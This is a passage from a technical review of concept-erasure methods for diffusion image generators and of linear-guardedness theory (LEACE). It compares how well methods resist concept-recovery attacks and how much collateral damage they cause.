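SuMa itself builds a target subspace from these learned embeddings and a reference subspace from embeddings at an early stage of their training. After 50 of 500 steps, the embedding for Grumpy Cat typically produces an ordinary cat, and the one for R2-D2 produces some other robot. SuMa then retrains the cross-attention matrices to reduce

$$\sum_{i,j}\big\|W_i\,u_j-P_i\,W_i\,u_j\big\|^2$$

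where $u_j$ is the text encoder's output for the $j$-th target embedding, $W_i$ is the key or value matrix in layer $i$, and $P_i$ projects onto the reference subspace for that layer. The sum is zero when the target's keys and values lie entirely within the reference subspace. A second term protects the reference subspace, and SuMa also includes Concept Ablation's training loss.

The table shows how often Concept Inversion recovered the concept in Stable Diffusion 1.4, with FID on COCO captions in brackets. The unmodified model has an FID of 17.0.

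| Method | Kinds of object | Celebrities | Van Gogh | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Ablation | 78% (19.3) | 87% (18.2) | 79% (18.0) | 97% (18.4) |
| STEREO | 5% (27.3) | 2% (26.3) | 0% (28.0) | 3% (27.0) |
| SuMa | 12% (18.3) | 9% (17.9) | 5% (17.2) | 17% (22.3) |

SuMa resisted the attack about as well as STEREO and did much less damage to ordinary images, except after erasing characters. The ablations show that the choice of reference embeddings matters as well as the number of dimensions. When Nguyen and colleagues took the reference embeddings from step 70 instead of step 50, recovery rose from 12% to 56% for kinds of object and from 17% to 83% for characters. By step 70 the reference embeddings already resembled the target, so moving the target there changed too little.

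The subspace loss was also not enough on its own. With both it and Concept Ablation's loss, which trains the noise estimate, the attack recovered Van Gogh's style 5% of the time, compared with 76% for the subspace loss alone and 79% for Concept Ablation alone.

Another variant pushed the target's keys and values out of the target subspace without specifying where they should go. Recovery of Van Gogh's style fell slightly, from 5% to 3%, but FID worsened from 17.2 to 20.3. Both versions used the same kind of target subspace, so the extra damage came from what replaced the concept, not from extra dimensions.

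SuMa works less well for nudity, because the early embeddings already produce nude figures and can't serve as a reference. The pushing variant can handle nudity, but it raised FID to 22.1.

### Adding dimensions after each successful attack

SAFER expands its subspace with more pictures of the concept. PARSE, introduced in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026), expands its own after successful attacks. It works on the value vectors in cross-attention and starts with the text encoder's vocabulary. For each token, it records how the noise estimate changes when the prompt contains that token instead of being empty. It selects the tokens whose effect is most similar to the target's, then uses CLIP to check that images generated from them show the target. The tokens that pass supply the directions to erase, and the other tokens supply a subspace to retain.

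If the columns of $R$ are an orthonormal basis of the retained subspace, PARSE replaces the directions to erase, $E$, with $(I-RR^{\top})E$, makes these orthonormal and projects them out. Anything inside the retained subspace stays unchanged, including whatever the target shares with retained concepts.

The choice of $R$ therefore matters a lot. The retained set has about 40,000 tokens on average, but the prompt embedding has only 768 dimensions per token. The full set would almost certainly span the whole space and leave nothing to erase, so a usable basis has to be much smaller.

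PARSE then attacks its own edited model with textual inversion, for up to five rounds. It scales the value vector of each new embedding to length 1 and removes the components in the erased and retained subspaces. If the remainder is longer than 0.6, PARSE adds its direction to the erased subspace.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept Inversion recovered nudity in 3% of cases after PARSE, Van Gogh's style in 6% and garbage trucks in 9%. After AdaVD, which projects out one direction per token, it recovered them in 86%, 75% and 95%. PARSE differs from AdaVD in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of dimensions. The ablation comes closer to doing so, because every version in the table starts with the same token search. FID is again in brackets.

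| Version | Nudity | Van Gogh | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial subspace | 22% (15.15) | 20% (14.55) | 26% (14.70) |
| Initial subspace, with protection | 24% (14.70) | 10% (14.28) | 13% (14.38) |
| Expanded subspace | 4% (15.20) | 8% (14.40) | 11% (14.55) |
| Expanded subspace, with protection | 3% (14.24) | 6% (14.30) | 9% (14.42) |

Expansion made the largest difference for nudity. For the other two concepts, protecting the retained subspace helped almost as much as expansion, even though protection removes less from the model. When Saha and colleagues used expansion without the initial token search or the protection, recovery was 62.5% for nudity, 44% for Van Gogh and 62% for garbage trucks. A few directions from successful attacks were therefore a poor substitute for a good initial subspace.

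Most of the attack rates in the ablation are whole percentages, unlike those in the main results, so they may come from fewer images. The attack is the same kind PARSE uses to choose its extra directions, which favours the expanded versions. But a search for harmful combinations of existing tokens gave similar results. With protection in place, expansion reduced the search's success rate from 27% to 5% for nudity and from 6% to zero for garbage trucks.

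### More of the concept or more of everything

The extra dimensions in these experiments seem to hold more of the concept. If removing them only took out more of everything, FID should get worse whenever recovery falls. In the PARSE ablation, expansion left FID almost unchanged for Van Gogh and garbage trucks. For nudity, with protection in place, FID improved from 14.70 to 14.24 after expansion. It is hard to see why removing more directions would improve everyday pictures, so differences this small may not mean much.

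Going from two embeddings to three in the SuMa experiment had a larger effect, but one that is harder to interpret. A random direction in a 768-dimensional space holds on average only 0.13% of another random vector's squared length, so removing an arbitrary third direction should have changed little. But the experiment used STEREO's procedure, which retrains the model rather than simply projecting. In the main comparison, STEREO raised FID from 17 to about 27. Nguyen and colleagues report no FID for the versions with two and three embeddings, so the third embedding may have made the attack fail partly by damaging the model in general.

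Neither ablation varies the number of dimensions alone or includes a control with equally many directions from an unrelated concept. If erasing three teapot embeddings, for example, also made garbage trucks hard to recover, the extra dimensions would be causing general damage. FID also can't show whether the extra dimensions belong to the garbage truck alone or to lorries in general.

Three dimensions may also be enough only for narrow concepts such as Grumpy Cat. The unsafe phrases in the CALM study spread over far more directions, so a few extra dimensions would probably cover little of a category as broad as hate or violence.

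## Concepts that share directions, and the harm to related concepts

A concept direction can miss part of its concept and also include parts of other concepts. Snoopy is a dog and a cartoon character, so adding "with Snoopy" to a prompt makes the picture more like a cartoon and puts a dog in it. CASteer's steering vector is the average change in activations, so it includes both of these effects. Subtracting the vector therefore also weakens features that the model uses to draw Mickey Mouse, Pikachu and ordinary dogs.

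Suppose a layer has one coordinate for what is unique to Snoopy and another for what cartoon characters have in common. The Snoopy direction is $f=(0.71,0.71)$, a patch of Snoopy is $(4,4)$ and a patch of Mickey is $(0,4)$. The Mickey patch contains nothing specific to Snoopy, but its dot product with $f$ is 2.83. CASteer's default reflection turns the Mickey patch into $(-4,0)$, which removes what it shares with other cartoon characters. Clipping doesn't prevent this, because the dot product is positive.

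### How often steering fires on the wrong concept

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, measured how common such errors are. At the default threshold (presumably a dot product of zero), steering was wrongly triggered by 65% of activations from retained concepts and missed 21% of those from the target. With a higher threshold, steering causes fewer false alarms but misses more of the target. In one of their examples, erasing Sonic turned Snoopy into an ordinary dog.

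This is compatible with the low Snoopy scores that Gaintseva and colleagues found in pictures of Pikachu and a dog, since a low score can still be above zero. The 65% measures how often steering is triggered, not how much damage it does. CASteer subtracts in proportion to the score, so many of the false alarms may hardly change the picture.

### Removing only part of the overlap

RASteer corrects the direction before steering. It computes a steering vector for each retained concept, and these vectors span a retain subspace with orthonormal basis $u_1,\dots,u_k$. The overlap is the share of the target direction's squared length that lies in this subspace:

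$$o=\sum_i (u_i\cdot f)^2$$

RASteer subtracts a fraction $\lambda$ of the shared part and scales the result to length 1:

$$d=\frac{f-\lambda\sum_i (u_i\cdot f)\,u_i}{\big\|f-\lambda\sum_i (u_i\cdot f)\,u_i\big\|},\qquad \lambda=1-o$$

It then steers in the same way as clipped CASteer, with $d$ in place of $f$.

With $\lambda=1$, $d$ is orthogonal to the whole retain subspace, so steering leaves any activation inside that subspace unchanged. But when Wu and colleagues tried this, Snoopy remained recognisable. His cartoon-dog features are part of what makes him recognisable, and steering with this $d$ does not remove them.

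In the two-coordinate example, the overlap is 0.5, so RASteer removes half of the shared part. This gives $(0.71,0.35)$, or $(0.89,0.45)$ after rescaling. The table compares the three directions, using reflection in each case.

| Direction | Alignment with $f$ | Component in retain subspace | Snoopy patch (4, 4) becomes | Mickey patch (0, 4) becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0.71 | (−4, −4) | (−4, 0) |
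| Full removal | 0.71 | 0 | (−4, 4) | (0, 4) |
| Partial removal | 0.95 | 0.45 | (−5.6, −0.8) | (−3.2, 2.4) |

Partial removal suppresses the shared part of Snoopy that full removal leaves at 4, but it still changes Mickey considerably.

The overlap varies widely between layers and denoising steps, so RASteer sets $\lambda$ separately for each. At an overlap of 0.1, the component in the retain subspace falls from 0.32 to 0.03. At an overlap of 0.9, it falls only from 0.95 to 0.94, so the method protects retained concepts least where they overlap most with the target. Removing the component entirely would protect them there, but the resulting direction would have an alignment of only 0.32 with the original.

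### What RASteer removed and preserved

Wu and colleagues erased Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to check which characters were still recognisable. FID here compares pictures of a retained character before and after the edit, so a lower score means the edit changed those pictures less.

| After erasing Snoopy | No steering | CASteer | RASteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy recognised | 98.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
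| Mickey recognised | 99.6% | 94.6% | 99.6% |
| Change in Mickey (FID) | 0 | 180 | 82 |
| Change in SpongeBob (FID) | 0 | 135 | 84 |
| Change in Pikachu (FID) | 0 | 66 | 46 |

RASteer removed more of Snoopy than CASteer did and damaged the other characters less. When the target was Van Gogh's style, RASteer improved only the preservation of other styles. CLIP still detected Van Gogh's style in 32.9% of images, compared with 33.3% for CASteer, which is probably a difference of one image in 240. CASteer had the better CLIP score (20.4, compared with 23.4; lower is better). But RASteer changed Picasso's style less, with an FID of 79 compared with 200 for CASteer.

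RASteer did not have this advantage on Stable Diffusion 2.1. It removed more of Van Gogh's style than CASteer did (18.3% recognised, compared with 34.2%), but it also changed the styles of all three retained artists slightly more.

The retained characters and artists in these tests seem to be the same ones that define the retain subspace. Steering could harm unlisted characters more, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it may still affect concepts poorly represented in the retain set. COCO captions provide a broader test. After nudity erasure, pictures generated from these captions had an LPIPS distance from the unsteered pictures of 0.304 with RASteer and 0.351 with CASteer, a much smaller improvement than for the listed characters.

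In the nudity test on I2P, RASteer reduced detections from 612 to 13, and CASteer reduced them to 24 in the same pipeline. Excluding feet, bellies and armpits, detections fell from 286 to 10 with RASteer and 18 with CASteer. The choice of steering strength made about as much difference as the choice of method. RASteer's total fell from 13 at strength 2 to 4 at strength 3, then rose to 16 at strength 4.

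The choice of layers also affects the damage. When Wu and colleagues left out the group of layers they call "high", Snoopy was recognisable just as rarely, but the average change in the retained characters, measured by FID, fell from 70.8 to 61.7.

Another approach is to learn features that overlap less. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder to separate closely related concepts. In its experiments, suppressing "naked man" damaged "naked woman" less than it did with SAeUron, the earlier autoencoder method.

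### One baseline, two very different scores

Gaintseva and colleagues report 18 nudity detections after applying SAeUron, while Wu and colleagues report 372. Both counts cover the same eight body parts in images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from I2P prompts.

| Method | Gaintseva and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 646 | 612 |
| CASteer, clipped | 7 | 24 |
| SAeUron | 18 | 372 |
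| RECE | 66 | 83 |
| MACE | 109 | 100 |
| UCE | 182 | 130 |

*SAEmnesia* (2025) also gives 18 for SAeUron, but this isn't independent confirmation. Its SAeUron counts match those in the CASteer paper for every body part, and so do its counts for two other methods. Separate runs would almost never match so exactly, so the papers must have taken these rows from the same earlier results.

Wu and colleagues ran the baselines themselves, using official code or released weights with default settings, which may have put SAeUron at a disadvantage. *SAeUron* (2025) describes a threshold for choosing which autoencoder features to block and a negative multiplier for those features, both of which can be tuned for each concept. It also reports lower accuracy on concepts missing from the autoencoder's training data. According to *SAEmnesia*, the score of 18 required steering 205 features.

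Other results from Wu and colleagues fit this explanation. After SAeUron erased Van Gogh, CLIP still recognised his style in 98.8% of images. Yet SAeUron's nudity edit, with an LPIPS of 0.359, changed images generated from COCO captions about as much as CASteer's did. So the edit had a substantial effect, but perhaps on the wrong features. These results don't establish that the default settings caused the difference.

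The results of methods of this kind can depend heavily on their settings. The method in *SAEmnesia* left 47 detections when it steered one feature, and 9 when it steered two features with a much larger multiplier.

RASteer's 13 and SAeUron's published 18 therefore don't establish that the two methods are about equally good. Comparing 13 with 24 is better evidence because both numbers come from one pipeline, but using one pipeline doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. The results in a method's own paper usually reflect careful tuning, while a new run with default settings may understate what the method can do.

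### Unified Concept Editing

Some methods handle the conflict between erasure and preservation by solving for new weights directly, without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues published an early example, Unified Concept Editing (UCE), in 2024, and many later papers use it as a baseline. UCE builds on TIME, a 2023 method that edits cross-attention weights by least squares, and adds a term for concepts to preserve.

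UCE gives each unwanted concept an anchor, which is a harmless concept to replace it. Let the columns of $C_1$ be the embeddings of the unwanted concepts, those of $C_*$ their anchors, and those of $C_0$ the retained concepts. For a key or value matrix $W$, *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* states the objective as

$$\min_{W'}\ \|W'C_1-WC_*\|^2+\|W'C_0-WC_0\|^2$$

The first term makes the layer treat "Snoopy" like "dog", for example, and the second keeps its output for retained concepts unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives

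$$W'=W\,\big(C_*C_1^{\top}+C_0C_0^{\top}\big)\big(C_1C_1^{\top}+C_0C_0^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

as long as the inverse exists.

The two terms conflict when an unwanted embedding is a combination of retained ones. Suppose $W$ is the identity matrix, "dog" is $(1,0)$, "cartoon" is $(0,1)$ and "Snoopy" is $(1,1)$. The aim is to map Snoopy to dog while leaving dog and cartoon unchanged. No linear map can do this, because the output for Snoopy must equal the sum of the outputs for dog and cartoon. The formula gives

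$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-\tfrac13&\tfrac23\end{pmatrix}$$

which maps Snoopy to $(1,\tfrac13)$, dog to $(1,-\tfrac13)$ and cartoon to $(0,\tfrac23)$. A third of Snoopy's cartoon component survives, and both retained concepts change. Real embeddings have many more dimensions, so a few concepts may not conflict, but the risk increases with the number of concepts.

### Projecting the value vectors

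Instead of changing the weights, AdaVD edits the value vectors that cross-attention computes from the prompt. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Precise, Fast, and Low-cost Concept Erasure in Value Space*, chose the values because these mostly determine what a word adds to the picture. Let $v$ be the value vector of a prompt token and $t$ that of the target. The basic edit is an ordinary projection:

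$$v'=v-\frac{t\cdot v}{t\cdot t}\,t$$

For a name with several tokens, such as "Van Gogh", $t$ comes from the last token. In CLIP's text encoder, each token's vector depends only on that token and those before it, so the last token's vector contains information about the whole name.

Wang, Li and colleagues found that this projection can remove too much from other concepts. They therefore multiply the subtracted term by a gate, which is small when the cosine similarity of $v$ and $t$ is low:

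$$\delta=\frac{s}{1+\exp\{-p\,(\cos(t,v)-\varepsilon)\}}$$

Here $s$ sets the maximum strength, $\varepsilon$ the threshold and $p$ how sharply the gate switches on. The gate changes how much AdaVD removes but not which direction it removes, so any token that passes the gate also loses what it shares with the target.

Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, change the direction. Their method, CARE, records the value vectors of $M$ retained concepts as the rows of a matrix $B$ and computes

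$$d=\Big(\frac1M B^{\top}B+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t,\qquad v'=v-\delta\,\frac{d\cdot v}{d\cdot d}\,d$$

The inverse shrinks the parts of $t$ that are large in the retained concepts. The paper calls the matrix a covariance but doesn't subtract the mean. This is useful because a feature that all the retained characters share equally, such as being a cartoon, has no variance and would be missing from a true covariance.

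Suppose $t=(1,1)$ for Snoopy, the retained vectors lie along the second coordinate with a mean square of 1, and $\gamma=0.5$. Then $d=(2,0.67)$, which points mostly along the coordinate unique to Snoopy. With the gate fully on ($\delta=1$), CARE changes a Mickey vector $(0,1)$ to $(-0.3,0.9)$, while AdaVD's projection changes it to $(-0.5,0.5)$. But CARE changes Snoopy's vector $(1,1)$ to $(-0.2,0.6)$ instead of $(0,0)$. A very large $\gamma$ makes CARE equivalent to AdaVD, while a very small one brings it close to full removal of the overlap.

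CARE has the same form as the linear probe in the smile example, where projecting out the probe direction left part of the concept behind. CARE deliberately leaves part of the concept behind because other concepts share that part.

The table shows the measured trade-off with $\gamma=0.5$. Lower is better throughout.

| Erased concepts | Measure | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snoopy | CLIP score, Snoopy | 20.28 | 19.42 |
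| | FID, Mickey | 5.72 | 4.43 |
| Snoopy and Mickey | CLIP score, Snoopy | 20.29 | 19.45 |
| | CLIP score, Mickey | 19.93 | 22.55 |
| | FID, SpongeBob | 9.34 | 7.47 |
| Van Gogh | CLIP score, Van Gogh | 24.87 | 23.63 |
| | FID, Caravaggio | 6.84 | 4.80 |
| | FID, Andy Warhol | 8.36 | 8.59 |

CARE did better than AdaVD on both measures when it erased only Snoopy. When it erased both Snoopy and Mickey, it removed less of Mickey than AdaVD did. Mickey's score without any edit was 26.57. Upman and colleagues copied the AdaVD figures from AdaVD's own evaluation, so small differences could come from the setup. Running CARE with a very large $\gamma$ would give a cleaner baseline.

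AdaVD and CARE seem to change retained characters much less than RASteer does. After Snoopy was erased, the FID for Mickey was about 4 to 6 with AdaVD and CARE and 82 with RASteer. These numbers come from different papers, but the gap is probably real because two other methods have similar scores in both tables. For Mickey, SPM scored 33 in one and 36 in the other, and MACE scored 118 and 130.

The value edits may preserve more because they act only on tokens that resemble the target, which could also make them easier to bypass. In the PARSE tests, learned embeddings usually restored the concept that AdaVD had erased.

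### Rotating the weights

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* argues that methods such as UCE do avoidable damage because adding a correction to $W$ changes the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. In a small experiment with pictures of a cat, halving the key and value matrices had little visible effect. Rotating each column separately degraded the image, while applying one small rotation to the whole matrix changed the cat into something else without reducing image quality.

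The method, OCE, therefore multiplies $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $P$, which preserves all lengths and angles. The simplest version replaces $W'$ in UCE's objective with $PW$:

$$\min_{P^{\top}P=I}\ \|PWC_1-WC_*\|^2+\|PWC_0-WC_0\|^2$$

This is a Procrustes problem, and a singular value decomposition solves it:

$$M=W\big(C_*C_1^{\top}+C_0C_0^{\top}\big)W^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top},\qquad P=UV^{\top}$$

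Preserving angles also limits what the edit can do. If the key for "Snoopy" is 45 degrees from the key for "dog", it stays 45 degrees away after any rotation, so a rotation can't move Snoopy onto dog and leave dog in place. With equal weights and keys of equal length in a plane, the best compromise turns both keys by 22.5 degrees, so they end up on opposite sides of dog's old position.

The final version of OCE no longer matches each unwanted concept to its anchor. Let $R$ project onto the span of $WC_1$, and $R_*$ onto the span of $WC_*$. OCE applies the same decomposition to

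$$M=-\lambda_e(I-R_*)R+W\big(\lambda_0K_0+\lambda_rC_nC_n^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

The first term penalizes rotated targets that point outside the anchors' subspace. $K_0$ is the average of $cc^{\top}$ over the token embeddings $c$ in COCO captions, and the columns of $C_n$ are the embeddings of related concepts to preserve. The weights $\lambda_e$, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_r$ vary between tasks. In the experiments, OCE edits only the key matrices, so the value vector for "Snoopy" stays the same and the edit mainly changes how much each patch attends to the word.

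In the paper's tests on ten object classes, erased one at a time, CLIP still recognised the erased class in 2.7% of images with OCE and 13.5% with UCE, as in the SAFER tests. Accuracy on the other classes was about 98.5% with both. The difference was larger when many celebrities were erased together. The table also includes SPEED, which changes the weights only in directions that don't affect the preserved concepts. Each cell shows how often a face classifier recognised the erased celebrities, followed by the rate for 100 retained ones.

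| Celebrities erased | UCE | SPEED | OCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% / 90.9% | 3.2% / 96.5% | 0.6% / 96.9% |
| 50 | 38.9% / 88.3% | 4.0% / 95.1% | 2.7% / 95.9% |
| 100 | 58.7% / 76.8% | 5.2% / 92.7% | 3.4% / 94.4% |

UCE became worse at both erasure and preservation as the number of celebrities grew, as expected if the constraints conflict. But SPEED came close to OCE with an additive correction, so additive updates can't be the main problem. The simplest version of OCE, which also rotates the weights, did slightly worse than SPEED with 100 celebrities (7.6% and 91.4%). Much of OCE's advantage therefore comes from treating the targets as a subspace.

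The edit also took the 100 retained celebrities as inputs, so these results don't show what happens to people who weren't listed. As the number of erasures increased from 10 to 100, FID relative to the unedited model on ordinary pictures rose from 11.2 to 18.3 with OCE and from 17.4 to 28.1 with UCE.

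## What linear guardedness guarantees and what it does not

Many of the edits described so far project out a direction or a subspace. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved exactly when such an edit hides a concept from every linear predictor and derived the smallest edit that does so. Their theorem is about a layer's activations, and extending it to the finished image requires several further assumptions.

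### When every class has the same mean

Let $x$ be an activation and $z$ its label, such as "smiling" or "not smiling". A linear predictor computes $b+Wx$. The activations *linearly guard* the label if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, whichever convex loss one uses. (The cross-entropy that logistic regression minimises is one example.) The theorem is that this holds exactly when all classes have the same mean:

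$$\mathbb{E}[x\mid z=i]=\mathbb{E}[x]\quad\text{for every class } i$$

Under a convex loss, the average loss over several predictions is at least the loss of their average. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean. If all the class means are equal, this average is the same for every class, and always predicting it does at least as well as the original predictor. If the means differ, a linear predictor with a small weight along the difference achieves a lower cross-entropy than any constant prediction.

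An edit of the form $Px+b$ therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P$ sends every difference between class means to zero. A concept with two values has only one such difference, so $P$ has to remove only one direction. With $L$ values, the differences span at most $L-1$ dimensions, the same number as in the theory of concept subspaces above. Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions to erase 18 parts of speech from BERT, a language model. An older method, which repeatedly trains a probe and projects out its weights, removed 360 dimensions, and a new probe could still predict the part of speech better than always guessing the most common one.

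### The closed-form eraser

Many edits equalise the means, including one that replaces every activation with zero. LEACE is the one with the smallest mean squared change. If the activations have mean $\mu$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the formula is

$$r(x)=x-\Sigma^{1/2}\,P\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

The factors act from right to left. Subtracting $\mu$ centres the activation. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ whitens it, so that every direction has variance 1 and the coordinates are uncorrelated. $P$ projects orthogonally onto the span of the whitened mean differences, which keeps only the part that correlates with the label. $\Sigma^{1/2}$ converts this part back to the original coordinates, and LEACE subtracts the result from $x$.

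For a concept with two values and mean difference $\delta$, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x)=x-\frac{w\cdot(x-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta,\qquad w=\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

So LEACE uses both directions from the earlier smile example, measuring the concept along the probe direction $w$ and subtracting along the mean difference $\delta$. In that example, it replaces the smile coordinate with the value predicted from the brightness, $\mu_1+0.8\,(x_2-\mu_2)$, and leaves the brightness unchanged. Setting the smile coordinate to its mean also provides linear guardedness, but the mean squared change is 1.25, compared with 0.61 for LEACE.

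LEACE's smaller change helps preserve other information in the vectors. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, a classifier could still predict the person's profession with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 79.3% before.

### A concept that equal means do not hide

Suppose four activations are equally common, $(1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, and the concept is present only in the first two. Both classes have mean $(0,0)$, so the concept is already linearly guarded and LEACE leaves the activations unchanged. But the product of the coordinates still recovers the label, because it is 1 when the concept is present and $-1$ when it is absent. So does $|x_1+x_2|$, which is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. A network can compute $|x_1+x_2|$ with two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise.

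A linear rule can still get more than half the labels right. For example, guessing "present" whenever $x_1+x_2$ exceeds 1 is correct for three of the four points. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a convex loss depends on how large an error is, not just whether there is one. The rule's error at $(-1,-1)$ is large enough that its average loss is no lower than that of a constant guess.

A softmax over linear scores can also reveal a guarded concept. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied log-linear models, which compute one linear score per class and apply a softmax. They trained such a model on guarded activations for another task and asked whether the class it chose could reveal the concept.

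A linear classifier with two output classes can't reveal a guarded concept through its predictions, at least for a simplified family of models whose probabilities take only two values. Predicting the concept from a yes-or-no output amounts to thresholding one linear score. That is itself a model from the same family, so it can't do better than predicting the concept directly from the representation.

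With more classes, it can. For the four points above, take four classes with the weights

$$\alpha(1,1),\quad \alpha(-1,1),\quad \alpha(-1,-1),\quad \alpha(1,-1)$$

At $(1,1)$ the scores are $2\alpha$, $0$, $-2\alpha$ and $0$, so for large $\alpha$ the softmax gives the first class a probability near 1. Each class corresponds to one quadrant, and the quadrant determines whether the concept is present. Each score has the same mean with and without the concept, but comparing the scores reveals whether it is present.

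The general proof assumes that flat boundaries through the origin divide the space into regions, and that all activations in a region have the same label. It assigns each region its own class, whose weight vector is the sum of the boundaries' normal vectors, each signed to point toward the region's side. At any point in a region, that region's class scores higher than any other, because boundaries that separate the two regions raise its score and lower the other's, while the remaining boundaries contribute equally to both. Scaling up the weights then brings the probability of the correct class as close to 1 as desired, so the chosen class reveals nearly the full bit of information about a two-valued concept.

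Ravfogel and colleagues also tested this on BERT's vectors for biographies. After an earlier projection method had removed gender, log-linear models predicted it at most 2% better than the majority guess. But a softmax layer with four to eight classes, trained specifically to reveal gender, recovered almost all the gender information. This is a worst case, and classifiers they trained to tell two professions apart leaked much less.

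Attention has the same form because a patch's scores for the prompt's tokens are linear in its activation and pass through a softmax. Suppose a patch's query equals its activation, the keys of four tokens are the weights above with $\alpha=3$, and their values are 1, −1, 1 and −1. The output is then 0.99 when the concept is present and −0.99 when it is absent. A single attention layer can therefore make a linearly guarded concept linearly readable, although this example doesn't show that any trained layer does so.

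### Guardedness in steering

CASteer's steering vector $s$ is a mean difference scaled to length 1, so the theorem applies to it directly. On the activations used to compute $s$, steering without clipping at strength $\beta$ multiplies the difference between the class means by $1-\beta$. Projection ($\beta=1$) therefore makes the means equal, while reflection ($\beta=2$) only reverses their difference. Reflection still suppressed far more nudity than projection in CASteer's tests, so suppressing a concept does not require linear guardedness.

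Linear guardedness isn't sufficient for suppressing a concept either, even if every later layer is linear. It means that pictures with and without the concept can't be linearly distinguished by their activations, but all the activations could still contain the concept. The theorem places no condition on the constant $b$, so after projecting out a nudity direction, one could add the average component for nude pictures to every activation. The means would still be equal, but the model might now draw nudity for every prompt. LEACE keeps the overall mean, which is halfway between the nude and clothed means if half the fitting pictures are nude. For suppression, the mean of the clothed pictures would be a more sensible target.

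Averaging over patches weakens the guarantee further. Suppose nudity changes the mean activation by $(2,1)$ in the centre of the picture and by $(0,-1)$ at the edges, with equally many patches in each. The average difference is $(1,0)$, and projecting it out leaves $(0,1)$ in the centre and $(0,-1)$ at the edges. A linear predictor cannot detect nudity from one random patch, but subtracting an edge patch from a central patch still gives a mean difference of $(0,2)$. Later layers combine many patches, so guardedness for single patches is not enough.

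### From one guarded layer to the picture

The later layers of an image generator are nonlinear, so they might recover a guarded concept, as in the four-point example. But they were trained only on unedited activations, so in practice they may depend mostly on the linear signal.

There is evidence for such dependence in language models. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at the input to every block of LLaMA 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. SAL, an eraser that also guarantees linear guardedness but ignores correlations between features, raised the error to 3.24. Two edits with the same guarantee can have very different effects on the output, and some of the increase under SAL must be general damage.

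The edit is also applied to activations other than those used to fit it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that LEACE's guarantee holds on the fitting data but not automatically on new data. A new logistic regression trained on the fitting data after erasure outputs a constant by construction, so its failure to predict the concept there is not evidence that the edit erases the concept from other data.

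Estimation error alone can be large. Suppose activations have 768 independent coordinates with variance 1, and the true mean difference has length 3. With 210 examples per class, the error in the estimated difference typically has length 2.7, and projecting out the estimate would leave about two thirds of the true difference. Paired prompts with the same starting noise, as in CASteer, should reduce this error considerably. More examples don't solve the problem if the prompts being steered are of a different kind from those used for the estimate. Projecting out a vector estimated from prompts that name nudity openly may not equalise the means for prompts that only imply it.

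Editing the layer where a concept is easiest to detect may have little effect on the model's output. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from one BERT layer at a time. Erasing them from a layer before layer 8 changed the output only slightly, and erasing them from layer 11 changed it most, although previous work had found that probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers.

Editing several layers creates another problem, because each edit changes what later layers receive. Suppose the mean difference at a second layer is $(2,1)$, of which $(2,0)$ comes from the first layer and $(0,1)$ arrives through a skip connection. An edit at the first layer removes $(2,0)$, so the second layer receives a difference of $(0,1)$. Projecting out the original direction $(2,1)$ turns this difference into $(-0.4,0.8)$, which is almost as long. Projecting out $(0,1)$ would have removed the difference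 completely.

Belrose and colleagues therefore fit the erasers one layer at a time, computing each from activations that the previous erasers have changed. They call this *concept scrubbing*. In a diffusion model, the erasers would also have to be fitted in order across the denoising steps, so 70 layers and 50 steps would need 3,500 edits. CASteer instead computes all its vectors from the unsteered model, so its projection is not guaranteed to equalise the means at any edit after the first.

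The LEACE experiments described here all use language models or image encoders, and none of the erasure methods in the previous sections applies LEACE to an image generator. The closest test is CASteer's projection, which reduced nudity in Stable Diffusion XL without eliminating it. A direct test would fit the edits in order, use probes on new prompts to confirm that nudity is linearly guarded at each edited layer, and then count the nude images. If many remained, the model would have to be using the concept non-linearly, receiving it through an unedited route, or generating nudity by default.

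### When the label does not match the concept

Linear guardedness applies to the label, which may not match what people see in the picture. If the label records whether the prompt contained the word "nudity", some pictures generated from prompts with that word will show clothed people. The mean difference between the two groups then describes the average effect of the word.

A label can also correlate with something that the edit should preserve. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the mean activations for women and men after an edit that removes nudity completely within each gender. If women make up 80% of the nude pictures and 40% of the clothed ones, the means for nude and clothed pictures still differ by

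$$(0.8-0.4)(m_1-m_0)$$

Linear guardedness over the whole dataset requires this to be zero, so the edit would have to remove the gender difference too. He, Li and colleagues prove the general result that if two binary labels are associated, an edit that guards the first label both overall and within each value of the second must also remove the linear signal for the second.

If the edit guards nudity only across all pictures together, nudity remains partly readable within each gender. Suppose being a woman shifts the mean by $(1,0)$, nudity shifts it by $(0,1)$, and the share of women is 0.4 higher among nude pictures than among clothed ones. The overall difference between nude and clothed pictures is then $(0.4,1)$. After this direction is projected out, nude and clothed pictures still differ by $(-0.34,0.14)$ within each gender. The edit also changes the gender difference from $(1,0)$ to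 $(0.86,-0.34)$.

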